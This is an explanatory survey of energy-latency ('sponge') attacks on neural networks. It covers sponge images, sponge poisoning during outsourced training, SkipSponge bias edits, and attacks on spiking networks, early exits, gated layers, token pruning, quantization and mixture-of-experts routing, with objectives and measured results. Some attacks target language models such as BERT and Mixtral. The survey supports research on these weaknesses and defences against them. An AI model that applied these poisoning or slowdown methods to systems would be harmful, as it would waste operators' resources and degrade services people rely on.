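The 99th percentile is 29 times the median, and the tenth of requests that use the most energy account for about 60% of the total. Garland and Heneghan chose the mixture of tasks and the shape of the length distributions, so the exact size of the tail depends on their assumptions. Chung and colleagues' measurements on NVIDIA's B200 support the finding that energy use varies widely. Across the models they tested, problem solving used an average of 4,625 joules per response, about 25 times the 184 joules used for conversation.

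These figures overstate the energy-latency gap, because the requests also differ in input length and some of the models had reasoning switched on. Adamska, Smirnova and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the gap in *Green Prompting*. They sent 297,000 requests, one at a time, to three language models of similar size on an A100. Energy had a correlation of 0.9 with response length, while prompt length mattered much less. They capped some responses at between 10 and 100 tokens, so the variation was probably smaller than in a normal chat service.

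The clearest evidence comes from Shumailov and colleagues' simulator, because it compares texts of the same size and adds no measurement noise. Ordinary 50-character inputs to a task about resolving pronouns used 717 millijoules on average, with a standard deviation of 224 millijoules, or 31% of the mean. For ordinary 50-character inputs to a task about judging grammar, the standard deviation was less than 1% of the mean. Energy use can therefore vary widely or hardly at all among ordinary inputs of the same size, depending on the task.

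## Can an image make a classifier do more work?

An image can make a classifier use more energy, but the effect is much smaller than for text, and most of it appears only on hardware that skips multiplications by zero. Shumailov and colleagues increased energy use by about 1 to 3%. Unlike a translation model, which does more work when its output is longer, most image classifiers crop or scale every picture to a fixed size and run it through the same layers. Every picture therefore requires the same number of multiplications, but the number that involve a zero varies.

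### Where the zeros come from

Before a layer passes on its weighted sums, it applies an activation function to them. In image classifiers this is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a layer's sums are 2, −1, 0.5 and −3, the next layer receives 2, 0, 0.5 and 0. Half of these activations are zero, so the activation sparsity is 50%. Researchers often use density instead, the share of activations that are not zero. A different image produces different sums and therefore a different number of zeros.

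Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip that recognises the zero can skip the multiplication and often a memory fetch. In the classifiers that Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) tested for *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, 48 to 74% of activations were zero. Cnvlutin, an early accelerator that skips zeros, increased throughput by a factor of 1.37 on average, according to Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*. Samsung's Exynos 9820, a phone chip, also has an accelerator that skips zeros. It performs 2.1 trillion operations per second on a network with no zero weights and 6.9 trillion when 75% of the weights are zero, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*.

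Ordinary GPU software mostly does not skip zeros in the activations. A GPU is fast because many arithmetic units perform the same step on a block of numbers at once, so a unit that skipped a zero would have to wait for the others. NVIDIA's A100 can take advantage of zeros among the weights, but only if they follow a regular pattern of two in every four, which engineers can arrange before they deploy a model. Zeros in the activations fall in different places for every picture, so on a GPU running ordinary dense code, a picture that produces fewer zeros needs just as many operations, though it can slightly change the electrical activity.

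### What a zero is worth

Suppose a layer receives 10,000 activations, uses each of them in 500 multiplications, and has 5,000 weights. The chip fetches every weight from main memory once, fetches every non-zero activation once, and skips everything that involves a zero. In Shumailov and colleagues' simulator, a multiplication costs 3.7 picojoules and a fetch 1,950. With *n* non-zero activations, the layer uses

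energy = *n* × 500 × 3.7 + (*n* + 5,000) × 1,950 picojoules.

| Activation sparsity | Non-zero activations | Multiplications | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6,000 | 11.10 µJ | 21.45 µJ | 32.55 µJ |
| 30% | 7,000 | 12.95 µJ | 23.40 µJ | 36.35 µJ |
| 0% | 10,000 | 18.50 µJ | 29.25 µJ | 47.75 µJ |

When sparsity falls from 40% to 30%, the number of non-zero activations rises by 17%, but energy use rises by only 12%, because the chip has to fetch the weights either way.

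Most papers on these attacks report an energy ratio, which is the energy with zero-skipping divided by the energy without it. A ratio of 1 means that zero-skipping saves nothing. Here the ratio is 32.55 / 47.75 = 0.68 at 40% sparsity and 0.76 at 30%. If ordinary pictures have a ratio of 0.68, an attacker's picture can use at most 1 / 0.68 = 1.47 times as much energy.

Energy use often has less room to rise in a whole network than in this layer. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has a ratio of 0.871 on ordinary photographs in the simulator, so even an image that produced no zeros would raise its energy use by only 15%.

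### Searching for expensive pictures

Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge images in two ways. Both were white-box attacks because the extra energy per image was too small to measure reliably on a GPU.

The genetic algorithm uses the same trial and error as a black-box search, but it scores each image by the energy the simulator estimates from its zeros. To make a new image, it combines two of the best, using a random mask to choose which one each pixel comes from, and then changes some pixels at random.

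The researchers had to adapt this procedure to images. Random noise produced unusually many zeros, so altering every pixel of a promising image brought its density back down to the level of noise. They therefore changed only 1% of the pixels at a time. They also kept images from at least 20 classes in the pool, because density depends strongly on which class the classifier predicts.

The gradient method uses the model's parameters to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the activations, and then adjusts all the pixels together. It uses an optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS to minimise

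−Σ ‖*a*ₗ‖₂,

where *a*ₗ is the list of activations in layer *l* and ‖*a*ₗ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Minimising the negative sum makes the activations as large as possible. The method suits images because pixel values can change gradually, while a word can only be swapped for another word.

Large activations are only a rough substitute for many activations. The list (3, 0, 0, 0) has a norm of 3 and the list (1, 1, 1, 1) has a norm of 2, yet the second has four times as many non-zero entries. The gradient method still found the more expensive images on six of the seven networks. These are its results for five of them, with density measured across the whole network:

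| Network | Ordinary images | Sponge images | Increase | Ordinary density | Sponge density | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 mJ | 53.4 mJ | 3.1% | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50 | 160.6 mJ | 164.7 mJ | 2.6% | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.998 |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.2 mJ | 152.6 mJ | 3.6% | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.829 |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.9 mJ | 237.7 mJ | 1.2% | 0.781 | 0.788 | 0.863 |
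| MobileNetV2 | 85.1 mJ | 87.5 mJ | 2.9% | 0.873 | 0.890 | 0.996 |

The attack on ResNet-18 raised the density of activations immediately after the ReLU functions from 0.596 to 0.685. But many values inside the network do not come directly from a ReLU and are almost never exactly zero, so the overall density barely changed.

The genetic algorithm did worse on most networks. On ResNet-18 its images took 51.8 millijoules to process, practically the same as an ordinary photograph, and on MobileNetV2 they took slightly less energy than ordinary ones.

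Some ordinary photographs also require more work. Pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys produced the fewest zeros on ResNet-18, and pictures of wings and spotlights produced the most. Similar networks ranked the classes similarly. An attacker could therefore skip the search and send ordinary photographs from the classes that produce the fewest zeros.

### How high could the energy go?

The ceiling in the table comes from interval bound propagation, a technique other researchers developed to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. The technique starts with the full range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each activation could have. If an activation's highest possible value after a ReLU is zero, no image can make it nonzero. The ceiling is the share of activations left after excluding these.

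Suppose two pixels, *p* and *q*, each lie between 0 and 1. A neuron that computes *p* − *q* − 1.5 gets a result between −2.5 and −0.5, so its output after ReLU is always zero. A neuron that computes *p* − *q* gets a result between −1 and 1, so it counts as a possible non-zero.

The calculation treats every neuron separately, so the true maximum may be much lower than the ceiling. For example, if one neuron computes *p* − *q* and another computes *q* − *p*, the ceiling for the pair is 100%, but no image can exceed 50% because the two are never positive at once. The sponge images for DenseNet-121 came very close to their ceiling, so a better search could hardly have increased density there. On ResNet-18, they covered only about a quarter of the distance from ordinary images to the ceiling, and we can't tell from these numbers whether the search was weak or the ceiling was too high.

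### A stronger attack on other networks

Krithivasan and colleagues published a similar attack in the same year and reported much larger effects. They start from a real image and minimise

*L*(*x*) = *L*_sparsity(*x*) + *c* × *L*_ce(*x*).

The first term measures the network's activation sparsity. The second grows as the classifier's output moves away from the label it gave the original image, and *c* sets the balance between them. The algorithm raises *c* if the label changes during the search and lowers it otherwise, to give more weight to removing zeros. It also limits the total change to the pixels so the picture still looks normal.

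Across four networks, the attack reduced activation sparsity by a factor of 1.16 to 1.82. On an accelerator that skips zeros, it increased latency by 12 to 59% and the energy-delay product (energy multiplied by time) by 18 to 99%. If the extremes of both ranges belong to the same networks, energy alone rose by about 5 to 25%. Krithivasan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has 600 milliseconds to react to an obstacle. In that time, the accelerator Cnvlutin can process nearly 30 frames with the classifier VGG16, but only 21 under attack.

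Part of the disagreement with the 1 to 3% figure probably comes from what each group measured. Shumailov and colleagues include in their measurements the many numbers that are rarely zero, and memory traffic dominates their energy estimates. Krithivasan and colleagues also optimised sparsity directly instead of the size of the activations, and they tested different networks, some small. The effect of a sponge image therefore depends heavily on the network and the accelerator, and 1 to 3% is not an upper limit for all of them.

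### Plain images work about as well

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, looked at the images that the two original searches produced and noticed that they contained large areas of nearly uniform colour. So did the photographs with the highest density. They traced the effect to three operations that follow one another in most image classifiers:

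1. A convolution slides small pattern detectors, called kernels, across the image. A flat area contains no pattern, so most kernels give results close to zero there.
2. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts the results. It turns each value *x* into γ × (*x* − μ) / *s* + β, where μ and *s* are the average and spread seen in training, and γ and β are numbers the network learned.
3. ReLU sets whatever is still negative to zero.

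If γ is positive, a value survives when *x* is greater than μ − β × *s* / γ. Müller and Quiring found that this threshold is more often negative than positive in the early layers of common networks. If the threshold is −0.1, for example, a flat image might give values of *x* between −0.05 and 0.05, all of which survive. If a detailed image gives values spread evenly between −1 and 1, only 55% survive.

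This also explains why random noise uses less energy than photographs, since noise has no flat areas at all.

Müller and Quiring then tried two attacks that need almost no search. One picks the densest photographs from an existing collection. The other fills an image with almost the same value everywhere, adding slight noise so that the attacker can send many different images instead of one that a defender would soon recognise. They measured density after the ReLU functions:

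| Network | Ordinary photos | Genetic algorithm | Gradient method | Densest photos | Near-uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

The near-uniform images matched or beat those found by search on most networks. The searches took between 23 and 136 minutes per image, while drawing a near-uniform image took almost no time. Images that were dense on one network also tended to be dense on the others, so an attacker who can't see the target network loses little. Some cameras, such as those filming the sky or underwater scenes, will produce such images without any attacker.

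Müller and Quiring doubt that changing the input alone can raise activation density much further. An image has less influence on the activations in deeper layers. Even in the first layer, the kernels respond to different patterns, so it is hard to find one image that activates them all.

### Did other researchers reproduce the results?

Müller and Quiring wrote their own versions of both searches, and their average densities differed from the published ones by less than 0.04. Their genetic algorithm worked better on ResNet-18 than the original had. But te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) write in *The SkipSponge Attack* that they failed to reproduce the sponge results and that the complete code is not public, so they left sponge examples out of their comparisons.

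Müller and Quiring's successful replication is more informative, because it gives numbers for seven networks and a mechanism that explains them. Te Lintelo and colleagues do not describe what they tried or how far their results fell short. However, Müller and Quiring measured only density, so their work supports the claim that images can reduce sparsity but does not confirm how much this increases energy use.

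### Training a model to use more energy

An attacker who can interfere with training doesn't need special images. Cinà and colleagues call their method sponge poisoning. They assume that a customer pays someone else to train a model, checks only its accuracy, and then runs it on an accelerator that skips zeros. A dishonest trainer minimises

Σ *L*(*x*, *y*, *w*) − λ Σ *E*(*x*, *w*).

*L* is the usual penalty for wrong answers, summed over all the training data, and *w* stands for the model's weights. *E* measures how many activations are non-zero, summed over only the small share of the data the attacker controls. λ sets how much the attacker values energy use compared with accuracy.

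Counting non-zero activations exactly would not work, because a count jumps from 0 to 1 and gives training no direction in which to move. Cinà and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth approximation. Each activation φ contributes

φ² / (φ² + σ),

which is 0 when φ is 0 and close to 1 when φ is large compared with the square root of σ. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.99 and an activation of 0.001 contributes 0.01. If σ is too small, the approximation behaves like the exact count and training stalls again.

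They also tried the objective from the original gradient method, and it failed. On a VGG16 face classifier, with the attacker controlling 5% of the data, it cut accuracy from 77% to 19%, and the model used 25% less energy than a clean one. Making a few activations very large also conflicts with a standard training technique that keeps weights small. The smooth count avoids this conflict because many small activations satisfy it.

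With the smooth count, controlling 5 to 15% of the training updates was enough, and the share made little difference within that range. At the stronger settings of λ, the poisoned models used 1.22 to 1.57 times as much energy as clean ones in the simulator. The largest increase was again on VGG16 and faces, where the energy ratio rose from 0.627 to 0.984. No attack could have increased energy use there by more than a factor of 1 / 0.627 = 1.59, so the accelerator had lost nearly all its advantage. Accuracy on that task rose from 77% to 80%. In the other cases it fell by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

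Sponge poisoning increases the energy used by every input, so it brings the average close to the worst case instead of exploiting the gap between them. A customer who compared energy use across inputs would see little variation and no sign of an attack. A sensible energy limit is also hard to set in advance because clean models' energy ratios vary a lot, from 0.627 to 0.767 in these experiments.

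Wang and colleagues trained poisoned versions of MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two small networks designed for phones, and ran them on real devices. Their results suggest that phones with newer accelerators may be more vulnerable than older phones without them. That makes sense, because a processor that never skips zeros can't lose the savings from skipping them.

### Changing a finished model

SkipSponge, the attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, alters a model after training. It changes only the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums before the ReLU. A higher bias makes more sums positive and leaves fewer zeros. The attack works as follows:

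1. Run a small sample of data, no more than 1% of the training set, through the model and record the average and standard deviation of the sums that each bias affects.
2. Begin with the first layer that feeds a ReLU, and with the bias whose sums are most negative on average.
3. Raise that bias by a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, such as one half.
4. Measure energy and accuracy. If energy fell or accuracy dropped by more than the attacker allows, undo the last step and go to the next bias. Otherwise raise the same bias again.

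Suppose a neuron's sums follow a normal distribution with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of them are positive. One step of half a standard deviation raises the average to −0.5 and the positive share to about 31%, so the neuron is active nearly twice as often.

When allowed to lower accuracy by up to five percentage points, SkipSponge increased the energy ratio by 1.4 to 13.1%. The effect was smallest on ResNet-18 and largest on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. In the same tests, sponge poisoning increased the ratio by 0.1 to 38.6%. It had a much larger effect than SkipSponge on most classifiers, but a smaller one on the autoencoders and on networks that generate images. SkipSponge needs far less access. On one classifier, five images were enough for a 3.3% increase, though accuracy fell from 91% to 88%.

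SkipSponge is also harder to notice inside the model. Sponge poisoning increased the share of positive activations in every layer of VGG16 by 10 to 50%, while SkipSponge left some layers alone and changed others by only a few percentage points. Most of SkipSponge's effect came from the first layers, which have the most activations. But a customer who knows the clean model's accuracy might well notice a five-point drop.

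Te Lintelo and colleagues also replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Energy use then approached the maximum even without an attack. This leaves an attacker almost nothing to gain by reducing sparsity, but the network's owner loses the energy that sparsity would have saved on every image.

### Spiking networks

In a spiking neural network, energy use follows activity more closely. Each neuron adds up incoming signals over time, slowly loses part of the total, and sends out a spike when the total crosses a threshold. On hardware built for such networks, a neuron that doesn't spike causes almost no work. Designers estimate work by counting synaptic operations, one each time a spike crosses a connection to another neuron. Intel's Loihi-1 chip uses about 23.6 picojoules per synaptic operation.

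In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked three spiking networks that recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. The inputs come from real or simulated sensors that record events instead of full pictures or sounds. An event camera, for example, reports only the pixels whose brightness changes. The attack uses gradients to add and remove events so that every neuron spikes as often as possible while the network's answer stays the same.

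The attack raised the number of synaptic operations by 1.5 times for handwritten digits, 1.6 for spoken digits and 2.6 for gestures. It changed about 0.1 to 1.2% of the input positions, and at least 98% of the answers stayed the same. The networks settled on their answers about as early as before, or earlier, so a user watching only accuracy and response time would probably see nothing wrong.

Searching for a gesture input took about four minutes on an A100, which is far too slow for a live camera, so Raptis and Stratigopoulos also built a universal mask, a fixed pattern of changes that the attacker computes once and applies to every input. An attacker might apply it by tampering with the sensor's software or shining a fixed light into the camera's view. The mask increased synaptic operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24, and it was easier to notice because it lowered accuracy by 6 to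 10 percentage points.

The results for the mask show why the amplification factor can be a poor guide to the actual cost:

| Task | Amplification factor | Energy without attack | Added energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 1.24 | 59 µJ | 14 µJ |
| Handwritten digits | 1.19 | 3,400 µJ | 644 µJ |
| Gestures | 1.09 | 8,980 µJ | 808 µJ |

The gesture network had the smallest factor but the largest energy increase per input, 58 times that of the network for spoken digits. At one gesture per second, the mask would add 70 joules a day, or about 7 watt-hours a year. That is less than a typical phone battery holds, but it could matter for a small sensor that has to run for years on one charge. Raptis and Stratigopoulos calculated these figures from operation counts rather than measuring them on a chip. They also left out static power and the energy of updating the neurons, so the relative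 increase on real hardware would probably be smaller.

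## What happens when a network chooses how much of itself to run?

An accelerator that skips zeros saves work one multiplication at a time. Some networks skip much larger pieces, such as whole layers, depending on the input. An attacker can stop a network from skipping anything, but this only raises the work to that of running the whole network, plus the small amount needed to decide what to skip. An attacker can therefore add more work to a network that normally skips more.

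### Early exit

A classifier with early exits has small extra classifiers, called internal classifiers, attached to some of its intermediate layers. It handles an input in four steps:

1. It runs the layers up to the first exit.
2. The internal classifier there calculates a probability for each possible label.
3. If the classifier is confident enough, the network returns that answer and stops.
4. Otherwise the network runs the layers up to the next exit and tries again. The last exit always gives an answer.

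Some designs measure confidence by the highest probability. Others use the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is close to zero when one label has nearly all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. With a probability threshold of 0.9, an image that the first exit labels "dog" with probability 0.95 stops there, and one that gets 0.6 continues. Lowering this threshold saves more computation but produces more wrong answers.

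Suppose a network has three exits:

| Exit | Cost of stopping here | Share of inputs | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Second | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Last | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The network uses an average of 37 units of computation per input. An attacker who forces every input to the last exit raises the average to 100, which is 2.7 times as much. The increase for a single input ranges from nothing, if it would have reached the last exit anyway, to fivefold, if it would have stopped at the first.

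In general, if a design saves a share *s* of the full cost on average, an attack can multiply the average cost by at most

1 / (1 − *s*).

Here *s* is 0.63. A design that saved 90% would allow a factor of 10. The formula leaves out the computation done by the internal classifiers, which a network without exits doesn't need. A network under attack can therefore do slightly more computation than one without exits. Gu and colleagues note that under sustained load, the computation an adaptive design requires can approach or exceed that of its fixed counterpart.

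Attacks on adaptive networks have the same limit as sparsity attacks, but they depend on fewer assumptions about the hardware, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out. Even an ordinary GPU saves time when a network skips a whole layer.

### Opening the gates

*ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first attack on such savings. It targeted networks that skip layers in the middle instead of stopping early. In a typical design, each optional block of layers has a gate, a small component that calculates a number between 0 and 1 from the input. The block runs if the number reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.

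ILFO changes the pixels of an image so that as many blocks as possible run, while keeping the change small. Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *GradMDM*, write an objective of this kind as minimising

γ × (mean squared change to the pixels) − Σ min(*G*ᵢ, τ),

where *G*ᵢ is the value of gate *i*, τ is the threshold, and γ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the change invisible. Taking the minimum means that the search gains nothing by pushing a gate further once it is open.

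Haque and colleagues report that ILFO restored up to 100% of the operations the networks had saved, but the averages are lower. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, ILFO restored an average of 81% of the operations saved by SkipNet, a network with gated layers, on ordinary photographs and 84% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When SkipNet was trained to skip more aggressively, ILFO restored 50% on the photographs and 5% on CIFAR-10.

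These percentages measure how much of the saved computation an attack restores, not how much it multiplies the total. If a network skips half its operations and an attack restores 84% of those, the share it runs rises from 50% to 92%, a factor of 1.84. An attack that restored all of them would only double the number of operations.

Pan and colleagues found two reasons why ILFO left some gates closed. First, it pushes all gates up equally. Suppose two gates stand at 0.30 and 0.42, and the attacker can raise their sum by only 0.10 before the change to the image becomes too visible. Raising each by 0.05 opens neither, but raising only the second by the full 0.10 brings it to 0.52 and opens it. Their method, GradMDM, therefore raises each term of the sum to the fourth power, which gives more weight to gates already close to the threshold. Second, opening one gate often closes another, so GradMDM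 removes the part of each update that would lower gates that are already open.

With both changes, the attack restored about 99% of the computation SkipNet had saved on both sets of images. On the more aggressive version, it restored 73% on the first set and 30% on the second. The altered photographs also reduced SkipNet's accuracy from 77.5% to 36.2%. When the researchers added a term favoring correct labels, accuracy returned to 77.5% and the attack was just as strong.

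### DeepSloth

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) were the first to study attacks on early exits. They began with existing adversarial attacks, which aim to cause wrong answers, and found that these often made the networks faster. This is because an exit stops the computation when its prediction is confident, even if that prediction is wrong.

Their own attack, DeepSloth, makes every exit unsure. It searches for a change *v* to the image *x* that minimises

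Σ *L*(*F*ᵢ(*x* + *v*), uniform),

where *F*ᵢ is the list of probabilities from exit *i* and *L* measures how far that list is from giving every label the same probability. Equal probabilities have the highest possible entropy and the lowest possible confidence, so the attack works against both stopping rules. No pixel may change by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To compare networks, Hong and colleagues plot the share of images that have exited against the share of the full cost spent, and call the area under this curve the efficacy. It is roughly the share of the full cost that the network saves on an average image. They test MSDNet, which was designed for early exits, and ordinary classifiers with exits added, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with more classes.

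| Network | Images | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
| MSDNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% |
| MobileNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 57% | 6% |

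The attack removed nearly all the savings in every case, but the size of those savings varied. VGG-16 normally used roughly a quarter of its full computation on an average CIFAR-10 image, so the attack increased computation by a factor of about four. On Tiny ImageNet it already used about 60%, so the factor was only about 1.6. Accuracy also collapsed, which might alert the operator. However, a variant of DeepSloth that favours the correct label kept accuracy on VGG-16 at 81% and still cut efficacy to 0.02.

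These results assume a white-box attacker who computes a separate change for each image. That takes more computation than the victim uses to process the image, so an attacker who only wants to waste the victim's computing power would use more of their own. Applying one universal change to every image avoids this repeated computation but is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, a universal change lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62, and using a separate change for each class lowered it to 0.47.

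Images made to attack one network had mixed effects on others. Images made for MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63, but images made for VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet. Images made for MSDNet also reduced SkipNet's computational savings from about 50% to 32%, although SkipNet has no exits. Hong and colleagues suspect that the two designs have more in common than researchers had realised.

### Splitting a network between a device and the cloud

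Early exits can save much more when a network is split between a device and a server, because they can avoid communication as well as computation. A small sensor or camera runs the layers up to the first exit. If that exit is confident, the device has its answer immediately. If not, it sends the input to the server, which runs the remaining layers.

Hong and colleagues estimated the delay for MSDNet split in this way, with a round trip of about 11 milliseconds to a nearby Amazon server:

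| Images | Sent to the cloud before | Sent under attack | Average delay before | Average delay under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 99.97% | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms |

The average delay on CIFAR-10 rose about twentyfold, by far the largest effect in the study. The split had avoided 95% of the round trips, so an attacker could cause up to 20 times as many. On Tiny ImageNet, the split had avoided only a third of them, and the delay rose by half.

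The range of 1.5 to 5 that the paper's abstract gives for this test compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker needs to alter an image on a fast GPU, so it doesn't measure how much slower the system becomes. The estimate also covers only one device with the server to itself, so it leaves out any queue that forms when many devices send everything at once.

### Language models with early exits

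Engineers have added early exits to language models that classify text, such as BERT. Some of these models use the entropy rule. Others use patience, which stops the computation once a set number of exits in a row have each given the same answer as the exit before. If that number is two, a model whose first three exits all answer "positive" stops at the third. If the answers keep alternating, the model runs to the end, however confident each exit is.

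Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, designed SAME, an attack on both rules. One part of its objective pushes every exit towards equal probabilities, as DeepSloth does, and another pushes neighbouring exits towards different answers. SAME gives layers beyond the current exit more weight the deeper they are, because confusing an exit the input has already passed gains nothing.

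In each round, SAME uses gradients to find the words that matter most, generates 100 misspellings or replacements, and keeps the five versions of the text that run through the most layers. The next round starts from those five. SAME may change at most a tenth of the words.

Chen and colleagues measure the speed-up, which is the total number of layers divided by the number the model runs. On a task about the sentiment of film reviews, their results included:

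| Model | Stopping rule | Speed-up before | Speed-up under attack | Increase in layers run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Entropy | 2.40 | 1.10 | 2.2 times |
| RoBERTa | Entropy | 2.31 | 1.53 | 1.5 times |
| BERT | Patience | 1.66 | 1.05 | 1.6 times |

Across all models and tasks, SAME removed about 80% of the efficiency gain. RoBERTa held up better than BERT, which has the same structure, and Chen and colleagues think this is because RoBERTa was trained for longer on more text. As with images, attacks designed to cause wrong answers could make the model faster. One raised RoBERTa's speed-up on pairs of questions from 2.09× to 6.48×.

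*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar attack, WAFFLE, which replaces words with near-synonyms. The paper tested it against the entropy and patience rules and a third stopping rule, PastFuture, which also estimates what later exits would answer. On a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the attack cut efficacy from 0.34 to 0.11 with the entropy rule, 0.24 to 0.09 with patience and 0.51 to 0.17 with PastFuture.

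Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex stopping rules are more vulnerable, while Chen and colleagues found entropy and patience about equally vulnerable. Much of the disagreement disappears if we compare the share of its savings that each model lost. On this task, all three lost about two thirds, and PastFuture lost the most in absolute terms mainly because its original savings were the largest. On a question-answering task the shares were 71%, 81% and 86%, which favours Coalson and colleagues' view. However, their entropy model was built on BERT and the other two on ALBERT, so the stopping rule may not fully explain the difference.

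WAFFLE also shows that an attacker can slow a model without access to it, by using texts made for another model of the same design. Such texts halved the efficacy of a separately trained model, from 0.50 to 0.25. Texts made for BERT lowered ALBERT's efficacy only from 0.22 to 0.21, even though both used the patience rule. The slowdown depended on the kind of change made to a text, not on the number of words changed. In 84 of 100 highly effective texts, a subject no longer agreed with its verb.

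### Pruned tokens and reduced precision

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Patches of empty sky or blurred background often contribute little to the answer, so some models drop them partway through, a technique called token pruning. Suppose an image starts as 200 tokens and a 12-layer model drops half of them after the fourth layer. The layers then process 4 × 200 + 8 × 100 = 1,600 tokens instead of 2,400. An attacker who prevents the pruning raises that total by a factor of 1.5. The amount of computation can rise by somewhat more, because transformers also compare tokens with one another and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens.

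*DeSparsify* (2024) is one attack on this kind of pruning. SlowFormer, which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe, uses a small patch that the attacker computes once and pastes into a corner of any image. The patch makes the model keep most of the tokens it would have dropped, including those far from the patch. Pan and colleagues attacked A-ViT, one of SlowFormer's targets, by changing the whole image. Their attack restored 95% of the operations A-ViT had saved.

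Dynamic quantization saves work by doing most of a model's multiplications in a low-precision format. Activations above a certain size, called outliers, would lose too much accuracy that way, so the model separates them, multiplies them at higher precision, and combines the results. QuantAttack, also covered in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' survey, alters an image so that as many activations as possible count as outliers, while keeping the answer correct. At worst, the model does every multiplication at high precision, plus the extra work of separating the outliers.

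### Mixture of experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router chooses a few subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Every token therefore takes the same number of operations, whatever the text. The time can still vary, because operators often spread the experts over several GPUs, and every GPU has to finish a layer before any can start the next.

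Suppose eight GPUs hold one expert each, and a batch contains 8,000 tokens. If each token goes to two experts, the GPUs have 16,000 pieces of work to do. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, each GPU handles 2,000. If it sends every token to the same two experts, two GPUs handle 8,000 each and the other six wait. The total is still 16,000, but the busiest GPUs have four times as much work as they would under an even split, so the layer's expert work takes about four times as long.

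Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, give the general formula for the worst case:

min(*k*, *m*) / (*k* / *D*),

where *k* is the number of experts per token, *m* the number of experts on each device and *D* the number of devices. In the example, this is 1 / (2/8) = 4. The result can never exceed *D*, so here too the attacker can only take back what the design gained, in this case by sharing the work.

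During training, developers penalise a model for using its experts unevenly, but nothing enforces balance during inference. Huang and colleagues found that highly repetitive text upsets this balance. Repeated tokens produce nearly identical activations, which the router sends to the same experts. The attacker needs no access to the model and doesn't have to search for a special token, because repeating nearly any token has this effect.

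They measured the time to first token, which is how long the model takes to read a prompt and begin its answer. The table compares batches of attack prompts with ordinary batches of the same total length:

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 2.48 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.91 | – |
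| GPT-OSS-120B | 128 | 4 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.22 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 2.15 |

The factor for Mixtral stays well below four partly because the model does other work besides running experts. Another reason is that ordinary text doesn't load the experts perfectly evenly, so the baseline already includes some waiting. When only half the requests in a batch were attack prompts, the factor on eight GPUs was 1.61, and the ordinary requests waited as long as the attack prompts.

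On eight GPUs, Qwen3 could in theory slow down by a factor of eight, which is more than Mixtral could, but it actually slowed down far less than Mixtral did. It would reach that limit only if all eight experts that the router favours were on the same GPU. If experts were placed at random, the chance of that in any one layer would be about one in 14 million. The attacker can't choose which experts the text will favour and doesn't know where the operator has put them. The operator can place the most vulnerable experts on different GPUs. This helps some models, but not one like Llama 4 Scout, which sends each token to a single expert.

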